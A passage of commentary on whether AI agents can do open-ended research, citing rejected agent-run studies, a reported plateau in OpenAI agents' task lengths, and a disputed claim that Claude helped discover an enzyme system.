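AI agents have done less well on problems where no program can check their answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

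Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the agents had enough speed and technical skill to finish the work, but specialists did not think it good enough. A researcher like this may never notice that it has stalled, because it keeps producing complete studies. The mathematicians could use Lean to check that a proof worked, but in most research somebody has to judge whether a result means anything, and the agents seem to have been weak at that.

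OpenAI's records of its own research provide similar evidence. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam finds no growth between January and July 2026 in the length of tasks the company's agents could complete without help, although AI advanced quickly in mathematics during that period. This would be a real plateau if the tasks stayed equally difficult, but researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them more, which could hide improvement. Seven months is also short compared with a scientific career, though not by the standards of AI development.

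The best-known claim that AI contributed to a discovery in biology is disputed. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude relied on those findings, its contribution may have been closer to analysis than to discovery. Outsiders will find the dispute hard to resolve because they can't tell from a finished result where the idea came from, and an AI that talks to thousands of scientists has many opportunities to pick up unpublished ideas.
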